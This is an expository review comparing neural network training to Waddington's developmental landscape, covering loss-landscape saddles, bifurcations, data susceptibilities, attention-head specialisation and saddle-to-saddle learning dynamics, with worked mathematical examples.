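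Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the slope of the example's loss is 1 in both. With ε = 0.001, the minimum moves by 0.001 in the first direction and by about 0.1 in the second. If the curvature in some direction is zero, as in the two-weight network, H has no inverse and the formula gives no answer. With c = 1 in that network, giving an importance of ε to an example whose correct slope is 2 moves the curve of minima from ab = 1 to about ab = 1 + ε, but every point on the new curve fits the data equally well.

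The lowest point can also jump from one valley to another. The curve V(x) = ¼x⁴ − ½x² has equally deep minima at x = 1 and x = −1. Adding an example whose loss increases linearly with x changes the height to V(x) + hx. Even a tiny positive h makes the left minimum the lowest point, but a network in the right-hand valley stays there until h reaches about 0.38, when that valley disappears.

Statisticians use the same formula, extended to any quantity that depends on the weights, to estimate how a training example influences a model. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, object that it assumes a single stable minimum where H has an inverse, which degenerate networks lack. They also found that influence depends on what a network has already learned. In a small linear network that learned the features of animals and plants, the example "dog"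 at first helped with "sparrow", because both are animals, but became harmful once the network was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining the network without "dog" gave a similar pattern. The contribution of "dog" to the height of the surface had not changed, but the network had moved to a different part of the surface.

### What architecture and the optimizer change

Data and the loss function set the heights, but the architecture (the number of weights and how they are connected) determines which positions exist. For example, a network with one weight, f(x) = wx, can compute the same functions as the two-weight network. On the same data, its loss is ½(c − w)², a bowl with one minimum and no saddle. Adding the second weight creates the saddle and the two separate curves of minima.

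Adding still more weights can join valleys that were separate. With a second pair of weights alongside the first, the network computes f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x. The first pair can now move from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) without raising the loss, because the second pair can compensate. If a₁ = b₁ = t, setting a₂ = b₂ = √(1 − t²) keeps a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ at 1.

Skip connections change where training starts relative to the saddle. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a layer that multiplied its input by a now multiplies it by 1 + a. With a skip connection around each layer, the two-weight network becomes f(x) = (1 + a)(1 + b)x. The surface shifts without changing shape, and the saddle moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), well away from small starting weights.

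Skip connections help more in deeper networks. In a chain of ten weights, all equal to 0.1, the slope along each weight is the output error multiplied by the other nine weights, or a billionth of the error. With skip connections, the slope is about 2.4 times the error. In networks with nonlinear layers, skip connections can change the shape of the surface as well as its position.

The optimizer, the rule that turns slopes into steps, changes only the route across the loss landscape. For example, a higher learning rate for b sent the two-weight network to the other curve of minima. A penalty on large weights changes the landscape's heights, so it belongs with the loss function. According to *Patterning*, the architecture, the data and the prior determine the Bayesian posterior. These do not include the optimizer, so predictions from the posterior may fail when the route affects the outcome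 of training.

### Measuring the response to data

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) argues that data affect a network's internal structure indirectly, by shaping the loss landscape, which guides training as the structure forms. Studying this effect requires a measure that still works where H has no inverse. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang et al., 2025) proposes one called susceptibility, named after the physical quantity that measures how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

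The method replaces the single trained network with a cloud of similar networks that mostly have a low loss, using the same pull towards the trained weights as estimates of the LLC. Now replace a small fraction h of the data with other data. The height changes by hΔL, where ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Settings where ΔL is low become more probable, which changes the average of any quantity φ that depends on the weights. The susceptibility is the rate of this change, divided by a constant that sets how tightly the cloud gathers at low loss:

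χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Researchers can therefore estimate the response to new data, without training on it, from how φ and ΔL vary together within the cloud. In an ordinary bowl with a weak pull, taking φ to be the position of the weights gives the same shift of the minimum as the formula with H⁻¹. In a flat direction, the pull keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends on how strong the pull is.

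Baker and colleagues applied the method to a language model with about 3 million weights, the same design in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages. For each of its 16 attention heads, φ was the rise in loss when only that head's weights varied. They measured how each head responded to extra weight on individual tokens, then looked for the main patterns in these responses. The largest pattern, which accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The next accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest in all four training runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

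In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended this to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million weights. They sorted 780,000 tokens, each with its preceding text, by the model's responses and found 510 interpretable clusters. One contained the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions, and another contained words such as "thus" and "therefore". Half the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which examine a network's internal activity instead of its response to data.

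### Retraining on altered data

A stronger test is to change the data and train again. *Patterning* reports doing this with the 3-million-weight design. The team multiplied the loss on the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting. At 0, induction heads almost never formed. At 4, they formed earlier, and the models often had three of them instead of the usual one or two. Multiplying by 0 also changed how the models responded to numbers and parts of words, so the change was not perfectly targeted.

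In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) found a less lasting effect in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. They used an approximate form of the H⁻¹ formula, limited to the weights of one head, to find the text that most promoted induction heads. Much of it was repetitive, such as XML code or strings of meaningless characters. They then removed or duplicated up to 10% of the examples while the heads would normally be forming. Removing the most influential examples delayed the heads' formation and duplicating them sped it up, while the same changes to random examples had almost no effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength in either case.

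The two results probably differ because the teams changed different amounts of data. *Patterning* suppressed strong induction patterns throughout training, whereas Chen, Luo and Pan removed a small share of the text for a limited time. Induction heads also kept developing when Chen, Luo and Pan ignored 95% of the examples in a training window. This suggests that many examples pull the surface in the same direction, so removing the most influential few mainly affects how fast the heads develop.

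A second experiment in *Patterning* changed which solution the networks learned. Small transformers were trained to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "())(", so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only counting brackets. Testing a network on the omitted strings showed which rule it had learned, because a network that only counts accepts them.

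The team added strings that both rules classify correctly, which leaves the floors of both valleys at the same height but can change the ground around them. Adding strings that were almost nested raised the LLC of the nesting solutions and left that of the counting solutions nearly unchanged, so the free energy formula favoured counting. The team trained 100 networks on each dataset.

| Strings added to the training data | Solution the team wanted to favour | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
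|---|---|---|
| None | Neither | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | Counting | 0.004 |
| Almost equal in number | Nesting | 0.497 |

The last result went in the right direction, but for an unexpected reason. The team had chosen the almost-equal strings to raise the LLC of the counting solutions, but the LLC fell for both kinds of solution, and it fell further for the nesting solutions. A susceptibility describes the response to a very small change in the data, so it may not predict the effect of additions this large.

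Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, used the method to predict which data would make a task easier to learn. They trained a transformer with 15 million weights on 16 × 16 grids in which filled squares form an unbroken path from bottom to top. They filled each square at random with probability h, between 0.35 and 0.6, and kept only the grids with a path. The plain susceptibility to h mostly reflected how far h was from the middle of this range. They then counted only the loss on squares that had to be filled for a path to exist, given the squares the model had already seen. The susceptibility computed from this loss was positive at every h and largest when h was low, which they took to mean that sparse grids make paths easier to learn.

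As predicted, retrained models learned to produce paths sooner when the data had more sparse grids and later when it had more dense ones. But the useful signal appeared only after Hitchcock and colleagues had picked out the squares that mattered, which is harder when nobody knows in advance what a network needs to learn.

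## What the ball stands for: a whole network or one of its units

An embryo sends many cells down Waddington's landscape at once, and they end up in different valleys. A network in training is a single point in weight space, so it can end up in only one. If the ball stands for the whole network, the branches in the drawing can describe differences between training runs, but nothing divides within a run. However, a network contains many units that start out much alike and later develop different functions. The ball could instead stand for one of these units, which would make the network correspond to the embryo rather than to a cell.

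If the ball stands for a whole network, it moves on the loss landscape, which stays fixed as long as the data do. If it stands for one unit, its position is given by that unit's weights alone. The loss at that position also depends on the other units' weights, so the unit's landscape changes whenever those weights change.

The network with two pairs of weights, f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, shows this if we treat each pair as a unit. With c = 1, the loss is

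L = ½((1 − a₂b₂) − a₁b₁)²

For the first unit, this is the landscape of the two-weight network with a target slope of 1 − a₂b₂. Its valleys lie along a₁b₁ = 1 when a₂ = b₂ = 0 and move to a₁b₁ = 0.36 when a₂ = b₂ = 0.8. If the units start at a₁ = b₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0.5, training with small steps brings a₁ and b₁ to about 0.20 and a₂ and b₂ to about 0.98. Without the second unit, a₁ and b₁ would have reached 1.

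### A hundred memories learning digits

*A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks* (Boukacem, Leary and colleagues, 2023) applies the picture to individual units rather than to a whole network. It uses a classifier that Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield introduced in 2016, whose hidden units are called memories. Each memory has one weight for every pixel in a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, so researchers can view it as an image.

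The network measures how well an input matches each memory, divides the match by a fixed number called the temperature, and raises the result to the power n. Negative matches count as zero. Each memory also has ten labels, which set how strongly a match counts for or against each digit. Gradient descent adjusts both the memories and the labels. A larger n gives the best matches more influence over the result. A match that is 10% better counts 1.3 times as much when n = 3, but about 17 times as much when n = 30.

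Boukacem and colleagues trained 100 memories on 200 digits, 20 of each. With n = 30, the memories were almost identical at first and all came to look like a 1. By about epoch 900 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they had become a mixture of digits, mostly 1 and 9. They then split into two groups. One went back to looking like a 1, while the other became a mixture of 4, 7 and 9 and later split again. Memories that ended as 3s and 5s were still identical at epoch 1,800. Memories that ended as the same digit stayed together for most of training and turned into different examples of it only near the end.

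The order was mostly the same between runs, though it varied somewhat with the starting weights and settings. The network usually learned 1, 4 and 9 first, then 7, then 5 and 6, then 3 and 8, and finally 0 and 2. With n = 3, the memories spread across most digits at once instead of in steps, and from about epoch 370 the network began to recognise some examples of almost every digit. Most of the final memories were mixtures that did not resemble any one digit. Whether this design behaves like Waddington's drawing therefore depends on n.

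A run with only 1s, 4s and 7s helps explain the mixtures. With n = 30, the memories first split at a shape that resembled an 8 and then at one that resembled a 9, although the training data contained neither digit. The first shape was roughly half 1, and the second was an even mixture of 4 and 7. These intermediate shapes were mixtures of the digits still to be separated, so they are not separate fates.

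### Two memories and the saddles between them

To study a single split, Boukacem and colleagues reduced the network to two memories and two images, A and B. Until the memories separate, both are the same mixture of A and B, so two numbers can describe the motion of a network with 1,588 adjustable parameters. The first, α, is the share of A in the mixture, and the second, ℓ, is the strength of the vote for A over B.

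For the digits 1 and 4, this shared motion had two stable resting points at n = 20, each close to one of the digits. Around n = 30 there was only one, near an even mixture of the two, and at higher n there were two again. The resting points appear and disappear in saddle-node bifurcations. They are stable only while the two memories remain identical. Any small difference between the memories grows, so each resting point is a saddle for the pair.

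These bifurcations show how runs at different values of n differ, whereas a split happens within a single run, when the memories leave a saddle. Because n is fixed during a run, no resting point appears or disappears as the network learns.

The saddles also affected how many memories reached each fate. Boukacem and colleagues trained 100 memories on 1s, 7s and 9s, starting them all close to a 1 or all close to a 7. At high temperature and intermediate n, both starts led to the same saddle, and the final numbers of 1s and 7s were fairly balanced. When n was low or high, the two starts led to different saddles. Most memories that started near a 1 then ended as 1s, while few that started near a 7 did. This is a weaker test than the ones Sáez and colleagues ran on stem cells, because Boukacem and colleagues compared saddles with known outcomes rather than predicting the proportions for new conditions.

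Raising the temperature stopped some splits. At n = 25, the network kept memories of all ten digits up to a temperature of about 0.85, in units where 1 is the match between a pure black-and-white image and itself. Above that, digits dropped out in roughly the reverse of the order in which the network normally learns them, starting with 0 and 2. Above a temperature of 1, only memories of the digit 1 were left. The missing memories had stuck at early saddles. Boukacem and colleagues compare them to stem cells that biologists hold at an intermediate stage by supplying the right signals.

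### Many moving landscapes or one fixed surface

Three years later, Boukacem, Mani and Francois (2026), in *Sandscapes*, proposed a simpler model, named after the way grains of sand shape a dune while the dune guides their movement. Each unit m has a position xₘ, and there are several target states ξ_μ, such as mature cell types or images of digits. The energy of the whole population is

E = −Σ_μ ln Σₘ exp(−β‖xₘ − ξ_μ‖²)

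The inner sum measures how well the units cover one target, and β sets how quickly a unit's contribution fades with distance. Because of the logarithm, moving another unit close to a well-covered target lowers E only slightly, while moving the first unit close to a poorly covered target lowers it a lot. Units near a target therefore make it less attractive to the others.

With only one unit, E is a bowl whose lowest point is the average of all the targets, so there is nowhere to branch. With two units, there can be a fork. Suppose the targets are at −1 and 1 on a line and β = 0.8:

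| Positions of the two units | Energy |
|---|---|
| Both at 0 | 0.21 |
| One at 0.3, the other at 0 | 0.23 |
| Both at 0.3 | 0.36 |
| One at 0.3, the other at −0.3 | 0.14 |

If either unit is held at zero, the other is at the bottom of a bowl. But the energy falls if they move apart, so the pair is at a saddle. From there, a tiny difference between them grows until they settle at about −0.89 and 0.89. This fork is in the landscape of the pair, and someone who examined only one unit's landscape at the start would miss it.

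The example also shows how a minimum for a small network can become a saddle for a larger one. Thériault's *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2025) reports this for dense associative memories, the family that includes Krotov and Hopfield's classifier. The weights that small networks learned were saddle points of larger ones, and Thériault used this to speed up training by starting with a small network and splitting its units.

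In the sandscapes model, each unit moves at the velocity

dxₙ/dt = −(1/(2βZₙ)) ∂E/∂xₙ

where Zₙ is always positive and adds up unit n's share of the coverage of each target. Apart from a little added noise, every unit moves straight down its own slope, and E never rises. The whole population is therefore gradient-like in the sense that Rand's school uses for cells, with E as the height and the factors 2βZₙ as the metric.

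Mathematically, the ball can stand for either the whole network or one unit, because the same motion has two correct descriptions. If the ball stands for the network, it moves on a fixed surface, and its position represents the positions of all the units. If it stands for one unit, it is one of many balls, each moving on a slice of that surface that changes as the others move. The usual reading of Waddington's drawing mixes the two descriptions, because the ball's position is that of one cell but the surface is fixed.

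Both descriptions apply equally to a neural network that trains on fixed data, with the loss in place of E. All the units are at the same height at any moment because there is only one loss, so the height can't show which units have specialised. Cells may have no joint surface, because one cell type can signal to another without a matching signal in return.

The joint surface also changes when the number of units changes. Boukacem and colleagues let 500 units settle around three targets, then removed all the units near two of the targets. The valley under the remaining units disappeared, and they moved back to the middle and split again to cover all three targets. When the team kept adding units slowly near one target, the landscape settled close to a binary flip, in which new units leave the first state and can reach either of the other two. Cells divide and die, so this could help explain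 why biologists find flips so often, but most networks keep the same number of units throughout training.

With 400 units and 600 digit images as targets, the model grouped the digits much as the earlier classifier had, placing 4, 7 and 9 on one branch and 3, 5, 6 and 8 on another. It also produced a family tree of mouse blood cells close to the textbook one, although its targets included only mature cells. Both results are partly to be expected, because units that have not yet split sit near an average of several targets, so similar targets share a branch. Such a tree may reflect how much the final states resemble one another as well as how the cells developed.

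### Attention heads as units

Attention heads are natural candidates for units in a transformer, because each layer contains several with the same design. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed the 16 heads of Hoogland and colleagues' 3-million-weight language model. They estimated a version of the LLC in which only one head's weights vary.

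The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. Wang and colleagues clustered the curves with a standard program, and the clusters closely matched the types the team had identified from the heads' behaviour. These types included induction heads, heads that attend to the previous token, and heads that memorise common sequences. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on general text, but their values diverged on code. Further tests showed that one was more important for patterns with punctuation and special characters.

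This is suggestive, but it shows less than the images of memories do. Similar LLCs mean that two heads are about equally complex, not that they have similar weights, and the heads started from different random weights. Each layer also had only eight heads, and the team chose the number of groups by eye. In three more training runs, groups based on the first run still fitted most heads, but the number of heads of each type varied. Two of the four runs produced two induction heads, and the other two produced only one. Some runs also lacked the stage in which the whole model's LLC falls.

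A head could also change function during training. At step 8,500, one head in the first layer was helping to predict a set of common sequences. By the end of training, it was helping a head in the second layer match nested brackets. Its landscape had presumably changed as the second layer learned, though the experiment did not measure that directly.

In a model simple enough to solve mathematically, attention heads move together at first and then separate. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, trained one attention layer to find the single token in a sequence that carries a hidden signal. Part of the signal was constant, and another part changed sign at random between sequences. All the heads first aligned with the constant part. They then stayed at a saddle before separating, with different heads aligning with different signs of the changing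 part. When each token was a list of 10,000 numbers, the separation began after about ten times as long as the first alignment took. Heads that started exactly alike would never separate under the average loss, so the separation depends on small differences in their starting weights or on noise in training.

The split also requires enough data. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small versions of the language model BERT on datasets of different sizes. Heads that track grammatical relations appeared abruptly as the dataset grew. In a solvable model like the one above, identical heads gave the lowest training loss when data were scarce, and specialised heads did so once the amount of data passed a threshold. If the penalty on large weights was small, then at intermediate amounts of data the heads differed only because they had fitted chance patterns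 in the sample. Divergence alone is therefore poor evidence that each unit has found a fate, since units can move apart without learning anything useful.

### Larger models

The evidence from larger language models is less direct. Wang and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on Pythia-70M, which has 70 million weights. Comparing each head's LLC on code with its LLC on general text separated most of the induction circuit's heads from the other heads, with one clear exception.

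Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten runs of each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of digits. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but every run with 160 million or 410 million weights did. The ability appeared suddenly, between one saved checkpoint and the next, and at very different times in different runs. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

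When the ability appeared, several heads had just acquired new attention patterns. Baherwani and colleagues copied the patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the checkpoint from just before the ability appeared, which restored most of the missing performance. Copying fewer heads helped less. The repetition task, for example, needs one head that attends to the previous token and another that copies. A fate may therefore belong to a group of heads rather than to a single head.

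The types can also overlap. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes induction heads from function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task shown in the examples. But it finds that the two are correlated in models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

These studies compare heads before and after a change or sort them at the end of training. Nobody has yet followed the units of a large language model to a common saddle and predicted how many would leave it to take on each role, as one could try to do with the hundred memories. A memory's position is easy to interpret because it has the same form as an input image, but an attention head's position is a long list of weights that means little without the rest of the network.

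## Whether branch points are forks in a changing surface or saddles on a fixed one

The hundred memories in Boukacem and colleagues' classifier split by leaving a saddle on a loss landscape that stayed the same throughout. When a cell takes on a fate, however, signals often reshape the landscape while the cell is on it. Waddington's 1957 drawing shows forks but not which of these processes produces them.

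### How cells reach a branch

Ferrell (2012), in *Bistability, Bifurcations, and Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, compared Waddington's drawing with models of two developmental processes: induction, in which a signal gives a cell a new fate, and lateral inhibition, in which similar neighbouring cells compete. Ferrell concluded that only lateral inhibition resembles the drawing, because one valley splits into two. In induction, the cell's valley disappears and the cell rolls into another.

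A valley disappears through a saddle-node bifurcation. The simplest equation for one is

dx/dt = r − x²

When r is positive, there is an attractor at x = √r and an unstable resting point at x = −√r. As r falls, the two approach each other, merge at zero and vanish. When r is negative, x falls without limit, because this equation has no second valley.

On the tilted curve V(x) = ¼x⁴ − ½x² + hx, the right-hand valley disappears when h passes about 0.385, and a ball resting there rolls to about x = −1.15. Returning h to zero restores the valley, but the ball stays on the left unless h falls below about −0.385. Waddington's picture lacks this kind of irreversibility, as Ferrell pointed out.

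A valley splits through a pitchfork bifurcation, as the curve V(x) = ¼x⁴ − ½rx² does when r rises through zero. A ball on that curve moves at the rate

dx/dt = rx − x³

This change is reversible, since lowering r brings the two new attractors back to zero, along with any ball resting in them.

A pitchfork also needs exact symmetry. If we add a slight tilt, 0.01x, to the surface, the ball drifts left as r rises, and a second valley appears on the right only when r reaches about 0.09. By then the ball is at about −0.34 and the new valley is at about 0.17, so the ball stays in the left valley. Lateral inhibition can come close to this symmetry because the competing cells are alike, but an outside signal usually favours one fate.

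Ferrell proposed replacing Waddington's surface with one that has many valleys and ridges from the start. Induction permanently removes some, while competition between cells creates others. Verd and colleagues give the worm's vulva and vertebrate mesoderm as examples of tissues that form by induction.

The same gene circuit can branch in either way. *Exploring the Mechanisms of Differentiation, Dedifferentiation, Reprogramming and Transdifferentiation* describes a model in which genes activate themselves and repress each other. With weak self-activation, increasing the repression splits the central state in two through a pitchfork bifurcation. With stronger self-activation, two new states appear some distance away through saddle-node bifurcations, and the central state becomes unstable only later. Between those two events, an undecided cell can stay in the central state even though both fates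 are available. Biologists therefore have to measure how strongly the genes interact to know which picture applies.

Noise makes the moment of commitment less exact. Camacho-Aguilar and colleagues write that the barrier between two attractors has to disappear before a cell can move from one to the other. Fontaine and colleagues also allow a random fluctuation to carry the cell out of its attractor shortly before the attractor would vanish.

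Some branching in embryos may need no change in the surface. Verd and colleagues describe an analysis by Manu and colleagues of the gap genes, which divide the early fruit fly embryo into regions. Some boundaries between regions stay in place because nuclei at different positions fall into different basins, although moving attractors explain others. Where basins alone explain a boundary, each nucleus's position determines its fate, much as the starting weights determine which curve the two-weight network reaches.

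### Both kinds of branch in the two-weight network

If the two weights are equal, a = b = u, and the steps are very small, training follows

du/dt = u(c − u²)

This is the pitchfork equation with c in place of r. Along this line, raising c through zero turns one valley into two.

In the full plane, the network already has two curves of minima when c is negative. The weights have opposite signs on those curves, and the origin is a saddle between them. As c passes through zero, the curves meet and reconnect into two new curves on which the weights have the same sign. A slice along a = b misses the first pair, so it shows one valley splitting into two, although the full plane has two valleys both before and after.

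Adding the earlier penalty on large weights, ½k(a² + b²), produces a true pitchfork. The origin is the only minimum while c is between −k and k. When c rises above k, the origin becomes a saddle with a valley on each side.

In ordinary training, however, the data fix c, so the surface never changes. With c = 1 and small starting weights, the network begins near a saddle and moves away from it. Someone who saw only the two final valleys couldn't tell whether they had appeared during training or had been there from the beginning.

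The time a system spends waiting can help distinguish the two cases. For equal weights, the product p = ab obeys

dp/dt = 2p(c − p)

If p starts at p₀, it reaches half its target at

t = ln(c/p₀ − 1)/(2c)

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With p₀ = 0.0001 and c = 1, t is about 4.6, or about 460 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Starting ten times closer to zero adds only about 1.15 to t.

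A system that has just lost its valley also moves slowly. On the tilted curve above, a ball takes about 75 units of time to pass the place where the valley was if h is 0.001 above the threshold, and about 240 if h is 0.0001 above it. This delay grows as one over the square root of the excess, whereas the delay at the saddle grows only logarithmically. *Time-dependent bistability leads to critical slowing down during floral transition in Arabidopsis* links a slowdown in a plant's switch to flowering to a landscape that changes over time. Both kinds of delay can look like a plateau in a loss curve, so a plateau alone is not evidence of a saddle.

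### Learning one component at a time

With c = 0.25 and the same start, the two-weight network reaches half its target at t ≈ 15.6 instead of 4.6. Now suppose a network has one pair of weights for each of two unrelated inputs, with targets of 1 and 0.25. At t = 8, the first pair's product is 0.999 and the second's is 0.005. The total loss has fallen from 0.53 to about 0.03. It stays near that level for a while, then drops almost to zero by t = 20.

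During the pause, the network is close to a second saddle, where it has learned the strong component but not the weak one. The loss therefore drops twice, each time as the network leaves a different saddle.

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out the general case in 2013 for deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. The task is to reproduce a target matrix. Any matrix can be separated into independent input-output patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Under suitable starting conditions, each pattern in a network with two layers of weights follows the equation for p, with its singular value as c. The network therefore learns the strongest patterns first.

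In 2021, Arthur Jacot and colleagues described this kind of training as movement from saddle to saddle. The loss levels off at each saddle, and the network learns one more pattern each time it leaves one. This description applies when the starting weights are very small. With larger starting weights, a network can begin so far from the first saddle that it never slows down there.

### Adding noise

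The 2013 solution leaves out the noise in SGD, which could in principle send a network to different saddles or change their order. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that the noise mainly changes how long each step takes. In a six-layer network that had to learn five patterns, both SGD and ordinary gradient descent learned them from strongest to weakest, but SGD was slower.

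They also derived how strongly noise affects the learning of each pattern. For a pattern with singular value s that the network has learned up to strength w, the noise in a two-layer network is proportional to (s − w)²w², provided the training targets are exact. The noise is small at the start, peaks when w is half of s, and vanishes when the network has fully learned the pattern. In a four-layer network, it peaks when w is 60% of s. A peak in the noise therefore shows that a step is under way before it is complete.

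The derivation assumes that every step uses new data, that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, that adjacent layers stay balanced, and that the patterns do not interfere with one another. In the experiments, the last two assumptions held only partly, but the order of learning and the peaks in the noise still agreed with the theory. The pace did not agree, since actual SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the patterns, while a simulation of the continuous model took about 30.

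Other evidence on noise is mixed. Corlouer and colleagues cite experiments by Nikhil Vyas and colleagues on transformers and image networks that were also trained on new data at every step. Switching from high noise to low noise partway through training led to the same solution as low noise throughout. But Scott Pesme and colleagues showed in 2021 that in a simpler kind of linear network, noise favours solutions that use fewer inputs, so it affects where training ends as well as how long it takes.

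### Adding depth and nonlinear layers

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long a nonlinear network takes to leave its first saddle. This time depends mainly on how many layers start with small weights. If r layers start at a small scale ε, the escape time grows as log(1/ε) for r = 2 and as 1/ε^(r−2) for r of 3 or more. For r = 1, it hardly depends on ε.

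A chain of equal weights with a target of 1 shows how quickly the delay grows. The table gives the time to reach half the target.

| Weights in the chain | Each starts at 0.01 | Each starts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 99 | 999 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 500,000 |

With three or more weights, the curvature at the origin is zero in every direction, so measuring only the curvature there would not reveal that a way down exists.

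The escape time is also inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation between inputs and targets, which is c in the two-weight network. Rawal and DeWeese estimated this strength from the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. After using one run to set an overall constant, they predicted the escape times for other targets and starting scales, and the predictions closely matched the observed times. The predictions also held under SGD.

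The second result limits how far the linear picture extends. If the network has a single output, several nonlinear features in the target leave the first saddle as one combined signal rather than one at a time. These features can partly cancel, which delays the exit for all of them. The theory requires some linear correlation between inputs and targets. It describes only the first exit, not how the network later learns the remaining, nonlinear part of each feature, so it leaves open whether further steps follow.

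### Adding many dimensions

The steps can blur in a large network. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) studied networks in which the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow together. They assumed uncorrelated inputs with equal variance and a particular random start with one layer at zero.

They found that training has two phases. In the first, the network aligns with the right patterns while its output and loss barely change. The length of this phase does not depend on how small the starting weights are. Visible learning follows after a delay that grows as log(1/ρ), where ρ is the scale of the starting weights. At time s log(1/ρ), the network has learned the patterns whose singular values are above 1/(2s), provided it has enough hidden units.

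For example, with ρ = 10⁻⁸, a pattern with singular value 1 emerges at about t = 9.2 and one with singular value 0.99 at about t = 9.3. Each takes about 2.2 units of time to grow from 10% to 90% of its final strength, so their steps overlap almost completely. With a continuous range of singular values, the patterns emerge smoothly from strongest to weakest, with no separate steps. Martin and colleagues prove this in the limit of infinitely many dimensions.

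This may help explain why a language model's loss keeps falling at its milestones instead of levelling off. But the result is about linear networks, and nobody has shown that a language model learns a comparable spectrum of patterns.

### A staircase instead of a tree

In Waddington's drawing, a ball that enters one valley can no longer reach the others. A deep linear network loses no such options at its saddles, because it learns the strong pattern first and the weak one later. Runs from different small initial weights normally pass the same saddles in the same order, rather than branching as Waddington's valleys do.

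The network with targets of 1 and 0.25 can also learn the weak component first, because it has a saddle where it has learned only that component. But this requires a very uneven start. If the strong product starts at 0.0001, the weak one has to start above about 0.023, over 200 times larger. The two routes still meet at the end, where the network has learned both components.

Each exit does involve one choice, the sign that a pair of weights takes, but both outcomes compute the same function.

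The source of the order also differs between cells and networks. *Dynamical landscapes of cell fate decisions* explains that two cells make the same sequence of decisions if their signals take them across the same bifurcations in the same way. Cells in different parts of an embryo receive different signals, so their paths can separate. Repeated training runs usually receive the same data, which is a good reason to expect their paths to stay together.

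Small language models mostly fit the staircase. The first four stages that Hoogland and colleagues found appeared in all five of their runs. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million weights as they learned to interpret ambiguous words. This ability, and the attention heads that may contribute to it, developed similarly in both models.

### When training runs end differently

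Two runs can look as if they have reached different fates when one is only late. In the two-weight network with c = 0.25, a run that started at p₀ = 0.01 has reached 86% of its target by t = 10, while one that started at p₀ = 0.0001 has reached 6%. Both would finish if given more time. Some of the small Pythia models that never learned to repeat a sequence of digits may also have been late, and training them for longer would be a simple way to find out.

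Runs can also share their main steps but differ in detail. In their "embryology" study, Wang and colleagues found that four runs differed most after the responses to different kinds of text had begun to separate. They examined only the first run closely and do not know what caused the differences.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a larger effect in sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity using a dictionary of learned features. The researchers retrained them with a new seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. In the second run, 91.8% of features had a match when the dictionary held 512 features, but only 54.5% did when it held 32,768. The two runs may have learned different subsets of the same large stock of features, which would be a weaker divergence than learning different mechanisms.

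A difference in generalization is stronger evidence of a fork. *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) describes three runs of an image generator on CIFAR-10, using noise from the same pseudorandom source. Late in training, one run separated from the other two. Its training loss fell to about 0.022, while its loss on test noise from the same source was about 0.048. The paper suggests that this run had learned the stretch of noise it was trained on. But each run's seed determined its stretch of noise, so the runs did not have exactly the same training data or loss landscape.

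*The Order Is The Message* (2026) comes closer to a fork on a fixed surface. Networks with the same starting weights were trained on the examples in different orders. With a fixed random order, the network generalized within 700 epochs, and five other seeds gave the same result. With ordinary random sampling, it memorized the examples without generalizing, and with a deliberately unhelpful order, it failed to learn. The average loss doesn't depend on the order of the examples, so the shape of the loss landscape can't explain these differences.

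However, the study tried the last two orders with only one seed. It relied on their agreement with earlier work by Alethea Power and colleagues, who also found that networks can start to generalize long after they have memorized their training data. The network that only memorized may therefore have been going through the same sequence of stages as the others, but further behind.

Real forks are most likely where the training data allow more than one solution, as in the bracket experiment in *Patterning*, where networks could either count brackets or check their nesting.

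Depth can make such a choice sharper. Suppose a network has two inputs that are always equal during training, and it multiplies each by its own chain of weights before adding the results. With a target of 1, it can rely on either input or any mixture of the two. Every weight in the first chain starts at 0.010, and every weight in the second starts at 0.012.

If each chain has two weights, the network ends up relying 41% on the first input and 59% on the second. If each has three, it relies on the second input for more than 99.9% of its output. Swapping the two starting values would reverse the result. Both networks fit the training data perfectly, but they would respond differently if the two inputs differed.

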